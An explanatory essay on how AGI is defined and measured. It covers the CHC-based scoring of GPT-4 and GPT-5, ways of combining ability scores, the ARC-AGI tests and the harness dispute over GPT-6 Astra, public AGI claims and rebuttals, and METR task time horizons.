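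The list comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which three psychologists developed from the results of many intelligence tests. People who do well on one test tend to do well on others, and scores on some tests, such as vocabulary and general knowledge, are especially closely linked. Factor analysis, a statistical method, explains such patterns with a smaller number of underlying abilities. CHC theory arranges these abilities in three layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning in the middle and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. Most major intelligence tests now follow this theory.

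*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists 16 broad abilities from an earlier account of the theory. Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch, and based ten areas on the rest, each worth 10% of the total score.

| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
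| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

An earlier version of the paper gave GPT-5 a total of 58%, which some people still quote.

On-the-spot reasoning means solving new problems without relying on habits or memorized methods. One sample question tests reasoning about other people's beliefs. Mary picks up a can of Pringles in a supermarket and walks to the cashier, but the chips inside are moldy. The system should answer that she doesn't know about the mold, since she can't see inside the can. Another task is a card-sorting test in which the system has to guess the rule from feedback and notice when the rule changes without warning. GPT-5 got full marks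 for questions about other people's beliefs but none for adapting to new rules.

The tests also include pattern puzzles. A system gets no marks if it scores below the human median, half marks from the median up, and full marks from the 90th percentile, so nine people in ten would miss full marks. Another task is to generate a short video of a grizzly bear catching a fish, which nobody can do without tools. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that 100% represents a "highly proficient" person rather than everyone with a college degree.

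### Why long-term memory scored zero

The memory tests check whether a system can retain what it learns. The system might read a new 3,000-word story and answer questions about the plot after 48 hours' worth of other experiences. It might also have to recite a limerick or use a cipher it learned earlier. The later questions come in a new session, and the system may not use external tools.

GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero on long-term memory storage because a conversation doesn't change the network. The model can reread the user's messages during a conversation, but a new session starts without them. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to amnesia.

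The zero depends partly on the test conditions. If a harness saved notes and inserted them into the next session, the model could answer many of the questions. Hendrycks and colleagues think such workarounds hide the weakness. They argue that feeding a model ever longer texts is expensive and won't work for tasks that require weeks of experience. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, although they recognize that a search engine can turn a test of memory into a test of searching. A product with built-in notes might therefore score zero under one set of rules and well under the other.

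### One profile with three verdicts

A total score can hide a serious weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues note that a system with no long-term memory storage could still score 90%, and they recommend publishing the whole profile. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to averaging the scores because strengths can then make up for weaknesses, and compares the average with stricter ways of combining the same scores.

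Suppose a system scores 100% in seven areas, 90% in visual processing, 60% in speed and 10% in long-term memory storage, and people have agreed to call it an AGI if it scores at least 80% overall.

| Summary | Calculation | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | (7 × 100 + 90 + 60 + 10)/10 | 86% | AGI |
| Geometric mean | (1⁷ × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.1)^(1/10) | 75% | Not AGI |
| Minimum | The lowest of the ten | 10% | Not AGI |

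With a pass mark of 70%, it would also count as an AGI under the geometric mean. The average is reasonable if people can give the system work that rarely needs its weakest ability, but the minimum is better if almost every job needs all ten abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts, which fits the minimum better than the average they use. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes a rule based on minimums. A system's score for each family of abilities is its worst result on any set of tests in that family, and it has to pass a threshold in every family to reach a level.

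The geometric mean has its own problem, because a tiny change in a score near zero can change it greatly. GPT-5's geometric mean is zero because it scored zero for memory storage. Fourati replaced that zero with a millionth of full marks and got 16%. If GPT-5 had earned 1% of the marks for memory storage, its geometric mean would have been 39%, while its average would have risen by only 0.1 percentage points.

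Fourati prefers to average over a range of means, from the ordinary mean to much stricter ones. This gives 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5. In support, he notes that versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a puzzle test based on the rival idea that intelligence is efficiency at learning new things. The match is weak evidence, because Fourati could have chosen other tests and another range of means.

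The choice among the three methods does not affect whether a system meets the definition of AGI that Hendrycks and colleagues give, which requires 100%. All three methods give that score only to a system with full marks in every area. The choice matters when people quote partial scores or accept a lower pass mark.

### Equal weights and the borders between areas

Knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics make up 30% of the total, and GPT-5 is far better at them than at the other seven areas. GPT-5 would score 74% if these three made up 60% of the total and 46% if they made up only 10%, with the remainder split equally among the other seven.

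Hendrycks and colleagues reply that equal weights reflect their "agnosticism" about which abilities matter most in an AI, and that other weights could be reasonable. But the result of equal weighting depends on how one divides abilities into areas. The list of 16 broad abilities treats long-term storage and retrieval as one ability. If we merge them and weight the resulting nine areas equally, GPT-5's average rises from 57% to 61%, its minimum from 0% to 20% and its geometric mean from 0% to 54%. Its abilities are the same, but its zero for storage is now averaged with its score for retrieval.

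Others have started from the same theory and chosen very different weights. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) proposes giving half the weight to sensorimotor ability, so a system with perfect cognitive scores and no sensorimotor ability would get 50%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (June 2026) separates CHC theory from such choices. Nobody designed the theory to judge AI, which is a point in its favor, but people adapt the tests, choose the weights and set the pass mark with AI in mind. The paper therefore recommends that they disclose these decisions.

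### Whether human tests suit machines

Morris and colleagues warned in 2023 that tests designed for people may not measure the same abilities in a computer. A short test can reveal a lot about a person because people who are good at one kind of task tend to be good at others. GPT-4 got full marks for working memory with text and none for on-the-spot reasoning, which would be a very strange result for a person. One good score is therefore weaker evidence of other abilities in a machine than in a person.

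Hendrycks and colleagues answer that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence, so human abilities are the natural place to start. They agree that the links between these abilities may not hold in machines, so they test many narrow abilities separately and do not give reasoning extra weight, even though it strongly predicts other abilities in people. They also define tasks instead of relying on fixed sets of questions, so testers can reword a question if a model may have memorized it.

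This is a good answer to the charge that they read too much into a few tests, but the list of abilities may still have gaps. Factor analysis finds abilities from how people differ, so it can't find one that all adults have to the same degree. For example, almost every adult knows that a sentence in a document they are reading is not an order from their employer. A test of this would be useless for comparing people but could be important for judging a machine.

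Burnell and colleagues cover more abilities, including attention, metacognition and social cognition. They also expect some human abilities to be irrelevant to machines, and note that machines already have some abilities that people lack, such as sensing distance with lasers.

### Scores and forecasts since GPT-5

In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' project page for their definition still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. *A minimal dynamical model*, published in November, also relies on their 2025 scores. Other people can grade a newer model, but they would have to use different pattern puzzles because the group keeps its two sets private. AGI Society found in September that GPT-6 Astra had not yet been tested directly on several proposed dimensions of general intelligence.

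A straight line through the totals for GPT-4 and GPT-5 reaches 100% in 2028 or 2029, but a straight line through their scores for memory storage stays at zero. Adam Khoja, one of Hendrycks's co-authors, is optimistic about both. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) argue that AI is already halfway to AGI and that most of the rest will take only ordinary research and engineering. In a later note on the article, Khoja gave a 50% chance of a score of at least 95% by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. That threshold is lower than the definition's 100%, but it still rules out a score of zero for memory storage, because averaging 95% over ten areas requires at least 50% in each.

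Henning, in *Continual Learning*, draws the opposite conclusion from the same score of zero. He considers the ability to keep learning the missing piece of AGI, and thinks nobody can predict when AGI will arrive while it is missing. If Khoja is right that memory needs only ordinary engineering, the total score is a fair measure of how much work remains. But if memory needs a new idea, a system could reach 90% and stay there for years.

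## ARC-AGI, a test that is replaced when it is passed

Hendrycks and colleagues mostly grade the abilities a system already has. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new ones. He designed a set of puzzles to test this, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC-AGI), and later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the test. It has had three versions, each harder for machines than the last. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the third version under one set of conditions, but the foundation declined to call it an AGI.

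### Learning instead of skill

Chollet argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence because developers can produce it by building knowledge of the task into a program or by giving the program unlimited practice. Suppose two programs play a new card game equally well, but the first practiced for ten million hands and the second for fifty. A test of skill would give them the same mark, while Chollet's measure would rate the second far higher, unless its programmers had written the winning strategy into it. He therefore defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, taking into account its prior knowledge, its experience and how hard it is to generalize to the new tasks. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI* quotes this definition.

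*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the paper that introduced the third version of the test, defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". A system that did most paid work better than people, but needed a thousand times as much practice to learn each job, might be an AGI under OpenAI's charter but not under this definition. The definition is also much broader than the test, whose puzzles and simple games cover only a few of the skills people learn.

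### A puzzle from 2019 and a game from 2026

A puzzle in the first version consists of a few pairs of colored grids and one grid without a partner. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to the last grid. In one public puzzle, each pair has a 3 × 3 grid and a 9 × 9 grid. The rule is to replace each colored cell of the small grid with a copy of the whole small grid, and each black cell with an empty block. People take about 30 seconds on average to solve a puzzle from this version. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorizing old solutions doesn't help.

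The third version, released in March 2026, consists of 135 games without instructions. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid, can press a few keys or click on a cell, and has to discover how the game works and how to win. In a game called cd82, one key rotates a bucket and another pours or dips paint. The player has to reproduce a pattern shown in the top left corner by turning the bucket the right way before using the paint. Eight of the 11 people who tried cd82 finished all six levels.

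ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how two leading models of spring 2026 played the same game. By its sixth move, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 had identified what both keys did, but it never connected them with the pattern in the corner and scored zero. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 mistook the game for one about sand or for the puzzle Flood-It. The models often identified what an action did but not its purpose.

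A machine that takes *a* actions to complete a level scores (*h*/*a*)², where *h* is the human standard for that level. If the standard is 10 actions, a machine that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. A machine that beats the standard can score up to 115% on a level, and later levels count for more. Thinking time does not affect the score, because only moves in the game count as actions.

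### How ARC Prize set the human standard

To set the standard, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public in San Francisco. It did not select them for skill at puzzles or tell them that the test had anything to do with AI. They earned $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. Each person had one attempt per game. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only the games that at least two of them finished.

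ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* calls the games "100% solvable by humans", meaning that every game was finished by at least one person. The results for the 25 public games add up to 145 finishes in 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried another did. The selection rule also lets some very hard games through. If only one person in ten can finish a game, there is still a 26% chance that at least two of ten testers will.

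At first, the standard for each level was the second-best human result. In April 2026, ARC Prize replaced it with the median result of the people who completed the level, because one lucky early choice could set a standard that nobody else could reach. The median excludes people who never completed the level, so the standard is still higher than a typical person would meet.

*momom2's Shortform*, on LessWrong, called the contrast between 100% for humans and less than 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the foundation had chosen its measure to get the result it wanted. OpenAI later estimated that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games under the foundation's own formula. That is a good reason to distrust the 100% figure, but even 48% was far above any leading model's score when the games came out.

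### Three versions in seven years

The table compares people and machines on each version. The scores come from different sets of puzzles or games, so small differences mean little.

| Version | Average human | Early AI score | Later AI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2019) | 64% | 0%, GPT-3 in 2020 | 87.5%, o3 in December 2024 |
| 2 (March 2025) | 53% to 60% | 3%, o3 | 52.9%, GPT-5.2 |
| 3 (March 2026) | 48% | 0.5%, Opus 4.6 | 62.7% or 99.9%, GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 |

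The human figure for version 1 comes from *H-ARC* (2024), which tested workers recruited online. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people asked by the test's makers to try the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%. These scores are more than thirty points above the *H-ARC* figure, so whether a machine has reached "human level" on this version can depend on which figure is used.

Language models did poorly on version 1 for five years. GPT-4o scored only 5% in 2024, while the winner of a 2020 competition had reached about 20% with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations. Then OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, scored 75.7%. With 172 times as much computing, it scored 87.5%. That run cost about $4,560 per puzzle, while a person would charge about $5. OpenAI had trained o3 on three quarters of the public training puzzles.

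In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet called o3's high score on ARC-AGI a genuine breakthrough, but wrote that "Passing ARC-AGI does not equate to achieving AGI". His evidence was that o3 still failed some very easy puzzles. He predicted that it might score below 30% on the next version, ARC-AGI-2, and it later scored about 3%, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*.

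Version 2 kept the colored grids but used rules with more steps, so people needed about five minutes per puzzle. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* reports that GPT-5.2 reached the level of the average tester for $1.90 per puzzle. By April 2026, leading models were passing existing benchmarks easily, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*.

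ARC Prize suspects that some of this success came from training on large numbers of similar puzzles. A company can have a model invent puzzles in the same format, solve them, check the answers and train on the results, millions of times over. The foundation noticed that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, in its reasoning, referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6. ARC-AGI files use those numbers for those colors, but the prompt had not mentioned them. This shows that the model had seen a lot of ARC-AGI material, but not how much the material raised its score.

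For version 3, the foundation therefore kept 110 of the 135 games private and made them different from the public ones. When it launched the test, no leading model scored above 0.5%, and GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 later scored 0.43% and 0.18%. Part of the difficulty may have been visual. *DiG-bench* (2026) rewrote five of the public games as short strings of text, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level. But the rewriting lost some of the spatial logic, and ARC Prize's formula gives few points for clearing a level slowly.

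### What the two harnesses keep

The other explanation for the low scores was the harness. A game can take hundreds of moves, and the harness sends the model a new request for each one. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the official harness kept the model's earlier moves and short replies but discarded its private reasoning after every move. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized long records instead of cutting them, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

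ARC Prize had kept the harness simple because it wanted to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the people who wrote the harness. Its tests with Opus 4.6 had shown how much human help could distort a score. A harness built by researchers at Duke University raised the model from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but left it at 0% on another.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, ARC Prize published results for both approaches. The standard harness passes on only the notes the model writes. The "Provider Adapter", which uses OpenAI's own features, preserves the private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores and costs for the 55 private games used to test commercial models.

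| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, OpenAI's adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, OpenAI's adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

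The amount of reasoning hardly matters with the adapter but matters a great deal with the standard harness, where Astra did twice as well with no private reasoning as with a little. Perhaps a model without private reasoning writes more of its reasoning into its notes, which the standard harness keeps.

The standard score compares models from different companies using the same minimal interface, while the adapter score measures how well a model plays with the memory its maker designed for it. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports of the launch, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9%, scored with OpenAI's features, with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored on the standard harness. A fair comparison still shows a large improvement, from 7.8% to 62.7% on the standard harness, or from about 30% to 99.9% with OpenAI's features. The 30%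 is an OpenAI estimate for Sol that the commenter intenex quoted in a forum discussion.

The adapter seems fairer for a comparison with people. The testers in San Francisco could remember what they had been thinking one move earlier, and a person who lost every thought that wasn't in the notes would probably play badly too. The objection to the Duke harness doesn't apply to the adapter, which has only general features that any developer can use, and no strategies for the games. ARC Prize still has reasons to prefer the standard harness, because it can't inspect the reasoning that the adapter preserves and believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games without such features.

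In the adapter run at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected people to stay more efficient even after machines learned to finish the games.

Actions are only one measure of efficiency, and cost is another. The best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game, while ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 per attempt before bonuses. The action count also leaves out what a model learned in training, although prior knowledge and experience are part of Chollet's definition. The private games limit this problem because nobody can practice on them, but a company could still train a model on thousands of similar games.

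### The charge of moving goalposts

ARC Prize's refusal to call Astra an AGI revived an old complaint. In the forum discussion, intenex argued that a model must effectively be an AGI if it saturates the best-known test of progress toward AGI after the test's makers have repeatedly made it harder. Another user expected a fourth version of the test and joked about avoiding the phrase "moving the goalposts".

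The foundation replies that each version measures the "residual gap" between current AI and human-level intelligence, which the paper on version 3 calls "definitionally a moving target". ARC Prize also notes that it said at the launch of version 3 that saturating the test would not prove AGI. Chollet had said the same about version 1 in December 2024, before versions 2 and 3 came out. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, likewise described version 2 as a low bar for AI and not a test of whether a system is an AGI.

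So the foundation did not invent its caveat to avoid calling Astra an AGI. Its changes to version 3 since the launch, including the median standard, the bonus for beating it and the adapter scores, even helped the machines. But a reader of its publicity could reasonably, if mistakenly, conclude that a machine that matched the people in the data set would be an AGI. When the foundation released the human results, it wrote "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." It also wrote that AGI is here "when a system can learn like a human".

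### What a pass is worth

Failing a test can count against a system being an AGI even if passing doesn't show that it is one, as long as passing is a necessary sign but not a sufficient one. Suppose that before a new system takes the test, we give it a 20% chance of being an AGI. Suppose also that an AGI would pass 95% of the time, and a system that is not an AGI would pass 25% of the time.

- If the system passes, the chance that it is an AGI rises to (0.2 × 0.95)/(0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.25), or about 49%.
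- If it fails, the chance falls to (0.2 × 0.05)/(0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.75), or less than 2%.

Failing the test would nearly rule out that a system is an AGI. A pass leaves the question open but still more than doubles the chance that it is one. If passing were no evidence either way, an AGI and a lesser system would be equally likely to pass, and failing would be no evidence either. Anyone who cited the low scores of spring 2026 as evidence against AGI therefore has to accept Astra's score as some evidence for it. ARC Prize accepts this, calling the result "meaningful progress towards generalization". Co-founder Mike Knoop, quoted by TNW, wrote only that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

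A pass is strong evidence of general intelligence only if little else could produce one. ARC Prize points out that the games, unlike most of the world, have fixed rules and definite goals, so a system could master them and still be unable to do a job that has no clear definition of success. Failure is also weaker evidence than the foundation's slogan suggests. People have general intelligence, yet they failed 58% of their attempts at the public games. A score near zero on every game is much stronger evidence that a system lacks general intelligence than a score of 60% is.

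### When the designers run out of tests

Chollet has proposed a different benchmark event. He wrote in 2024 that AGI will be here when it becomes "simply impossible" to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Passing a single version of the test cannot show this, so replacing each version is part of the method. The event is also hard to date, because designers may fail to find such tasks only because they lack ideas, and a single odd task that defeats machines could postpone the event indefinitely.

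The time each version lasts gives a rough idea of how hard the search has become. AI took five years to pass the average person on version 1, less than a year on version 2 and less than six months on version 3. In February 2026 Chollet expected leading models to saturate version 3 in about a year, depending on how much the companies targeted it. According to posts that users quoted in the forum discussion, he said after Astra's release that progress had been about twice as fast as he anticipated. The difference may come from faster progress in general, more training for this kind of game, or both.

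ARC Prize is considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. If the next version asks for discoveries that most people could never make, a machine's failure would no longer show a gap between AI and ordinary people. ARC Prize would then find it much harder to answer the charge of moving the goalposts, because it would have changed its standard for AGI as well as its test.

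## GPT-6 Astra judged by several definitions at once

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Within a week, OpenAI's president and the head of Nvidia had said that AGI was here, and several researchers had denied it. They were all talking about the same model, so advances in AI between their statements can't explain the disagreement.

### The claims and the replies

At a press briefing before the launch, Greg Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" but said it was not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) recounts that when a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was now more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He ended with "Welcome to the AGI era." In an interview he went further: "For me personally, I do think we're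 there." Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that OpenAI did not make the claim in its launch materials.

His colleagues had given different answers shortly before. Sam Altman told TIME that OpenAI was not quite at AGI, but that by the end of 2026 it would have an internal system he would be willing to call an AGI. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said the company had come 80% of the way. Huxiu counts three answers from three executives in ten days. Chen's figure is the hardest to interpret because he did not give a scale for it. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that Altman, on a podcast at about the same time, called AGI "a very poorly defined" term and an "irrelevant marketing term".

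Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on X on September 6 that "AGI has arrived". He added that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's processors and that another 400,000 were coming (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, Fox Business). Huang had an obvious interest in the claim because his company sells the processors.

Huang had made the claim before. In March 2026 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman, "We've achieved AGI". *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* (Kahn, 2026) uses the remark to show how little people agree on the term. According to R&D World, Huang's test that time was an AI agent creating a popular app worth a billion dollars, which then "kind of dies away". He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

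Huang's test is easy to pass by luck. If a million agents each release an app with a one in a million chance of becoming a hit, there is a 63% chance that at least one succeeds, even though no agent is any good at business. Luck would help much less in building a company like Nvidia, which takes thousands of good decisions over many years, and Huang thought AI had no chance of doing that.

The psychologist Gary Marcus answered Huang within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes him as saying that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". But in a first reaction quoted by gleem in *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus called Astra "pretty impressive" and noted that several reports suggested a genuine advance.

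Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was sure someone would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected to the question itself. OpenAI has also described AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", and she asked which humans, at what, and with which tools.

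| Speaker | View | Test named |
|---|---|---|
| Brockman | AGI is here, in his personal opinion | None |
| Altman, before the launch | OpenAI is not quite there | None |
| Huang | AGI has arrived | None in September, a billion-dollar app in March |
| Marcus | Huang has not shown it | Ten tasks from a bet |
| Walsh | Very probably not AGI | Any trivial task that a child can do and Astra can't |
| Johnson | Nobody can judge without a stable definition | None |

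Two of Astra's critics named tests for AGI, but the two people who said that Astra was AGI did not. Walsh's test is close to the benchmark event that Chollet proposed, but one failed task would be enough to fail it. The result also depends on whether physical tasks count, since most eight-year-olds can tie a shoelace and Astra has no hands.

### Coffee, a degree and a job

On September 10 the AGI Society, which runs a research conference and a journal on AGI, compared Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed. It started from the premise that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted. The table lists the best-known of these tests, with evidence about Astra from the Society's comparison and from OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*.

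| Test | What the machine has to do | Evidence about Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Pass for a person in typed conversation | Results for earlier GPT models only |
| Lovelace test | Create something its designers can't explain from its design | Results for earlier GPT models only |
| Coffee test | Make coffee in a stranger's home | No robot tests in OpenAI's results |
| Robot student test | Enroll at a university, take the classes and earn a degree | Exam questions only, such as 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions |
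| Employment test | Do an economically important job at least as well as people do it | Benchmarks of office work, reports by early users |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Work out unfamiliar games | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness |

Of these six tests, only ARC-AGI-3 has a direct result for Astra. Nobody has shown a trial of Astra on most of the others, which is different from showing that it failed.

The Lovelace test is named after Ada Lovelace, who wrote in the nineteenth century that a computing machine could not originate anything. It suits a program whose author wrote every rule, because the author can usually trace a surprising output back to those rules. Nobody can trace a large neural network's essay through billions of numbers in that way, so on a literal reading almost any output of a language model might pass, including a bad poem. A stricter reading demands real originality, which someone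 then has to judge. Astra's work in mathematics is some strong evidence of originality. Mathematicians had proved that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 240 apart, and Astra helped lower this bound to 186.

The coffee test, which Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* says people often attribute to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, is harder than it sounds because the machine has to find the kitchen, recognize an unfamiliar coffee maker and handle cups without breaking them. According to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, AGI originally included physical activities like this, but most of the field moved to narrower definitions as robotics fell behind computing. Failing the test is weak evidence against general intelligence, since a paralyzed person would fail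 it. A robot that had practiced in thousands of kitchens might pass without being able to do anything else.

Goertzel proposed the robot student test. A Medley of Potpourri's *Artificial general intelligence* (2026) notes that language models can already pass degree-level exams without attending classes. The exams are therefore no longer the interesting part of the test. A student also has to remember in the third year what the first year covered, work with classmates and notice when a lecturer changes an assignment. The test therefore partly measures long-term memory, for which Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a score of zero.

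The computer scientist Nils Nilsson's employment test has a similar problem to the coffee test if doing one job is enough to pass. AGI Society's wider list of benchmarks includes Waymo's comparisons of its driverless cars with human drivers. A car that drives a taxi at least as safely as people do arguably passes the employment test, although it can't write a sentence. The test is a much better measure of generality if the machine has to do many different jobs, and that version is close to the definition in OpenAI's charter.

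AGI Society also warns against crediting Astra with another system's work. Within days of the claims, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow. An internal model more capable than Astra found the proof, and Astra then put it into a form that a computer could check. The result shows how far OpenAI's research had come, but only the formalization can count as evidence that Astra is an AGI.

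### Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks

The most detailed test in the September argument came from a bet. In December 2024 Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, agreed on ten tasks and bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. In outline, the AI has to:

1. watch a new film, follow the plot and the jokes, and summarize it without spoilers or inventions;
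2. read a new novel and answer questions about the characters and their motives that go beyond the literal text;
3. write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious inventions;
4. learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it;
5. write persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases;
6. reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language;
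7. write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human help;
8. write screenplays good enough for an Oscar, again with little or no help;
9. make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, again with little or no help;
10. translate any proof from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

AGI Society describes success at eight or more of the ten as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. Marcus estimated in September that Astra might meet one or two, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*.

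The evidence is strongest for tasks 4 and 10. Astra worked out nearly all the ARC-AGI-3 games when it could keep its reasoning between moves, though those games are played on small grids and are far simpler than a commercial video game. Its work on the Navier–Stokes proof shows that it can translate at least one very difficult proof, but the task requires it to translate any proof in the literature.

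Some other tasks are hard because they allow no errors. Task 5, for example, requires a brief with no invented cases. The head of applied research at Harvey, a company that makes AI for lawyers, praised the way Astra separates established facts from unsupported assumptions. On one of OpenAI's internal tests, Astra's hallucination rate was 4.2%, down from 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That test may have little to do with legal citations, but if each citation had a 4.2% chance of being invented, a brief with 20 citations would have no invented cases only 42% of the time. A lawyer or a second program could check the citations, but the score would then depend on whether the judges allow such help.

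Forrester objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI, and is clearly right about tasks 7 to 9. A system that fails all three can complete at most seven tasks, so it can't reach the threshold of eight out of ten without prize-worthy work in literature, film or science. Hardly any human could pass. Reaching the threshold would therefore be a very convincing sign of AGI, but a lower score is poor evidence that a system lacks the breadth of an ordinary person.

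Forrester also accuses Marcus of shifting the debate, because he helped write the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which requires only the abilities of a well-educated adult. The dates don't support the accusation. The ten tasks come from 2024 and the definition from 2025, so Marcus did not invent the harder standard to exclude Astra. But he has now supported two standards, and a machine could easily meet one and fail the other. For example, a machine with full marks on the 2025 definition might still write mediocre screenplays.

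### How long a task a model can finish

METR measures something narrower and therefore easier to quantify. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR gives a model more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, mostly by paying professionals to do it. METR then fits a curve to show how the model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and its 80% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 80%.

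An eight-hour horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long the task takes people. The model doesn't necessarily work for eight hours, since models are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete.

The horizon shrinks a great deal when the required success rate goes up. METR's original figures for GPT-5, as tdko, in *tdko's shortform*, quoted them in August 2025, were 2 hours and 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. The curve has roughly the form

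*p* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* is a number that says how steeply success falls with length. The two figures for GPT-5 give *b* ≈ 0.81, and this value can be used to fill in the rest of the curve.

| Success rate required | Longest task for GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes |
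| 90% | about 9 minutes |
| 99% | about half a minute |

The last two rows are extrapolations. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring it would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result. Still, the table shows why one person can say a model is able to do an afternoon's work while another says the same model can't reliably do ten minutes' work. Requiring a higher success rate shortens the horizon of any model that succeeds less often on longer tasks, including Astra. How much shorter it gets depends on how steeply the model's success rate falls with task length.

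The drop is less serious than it looks because the failures are concentrated in particular tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who learned which tasks were in the first group could rely on the model for those.

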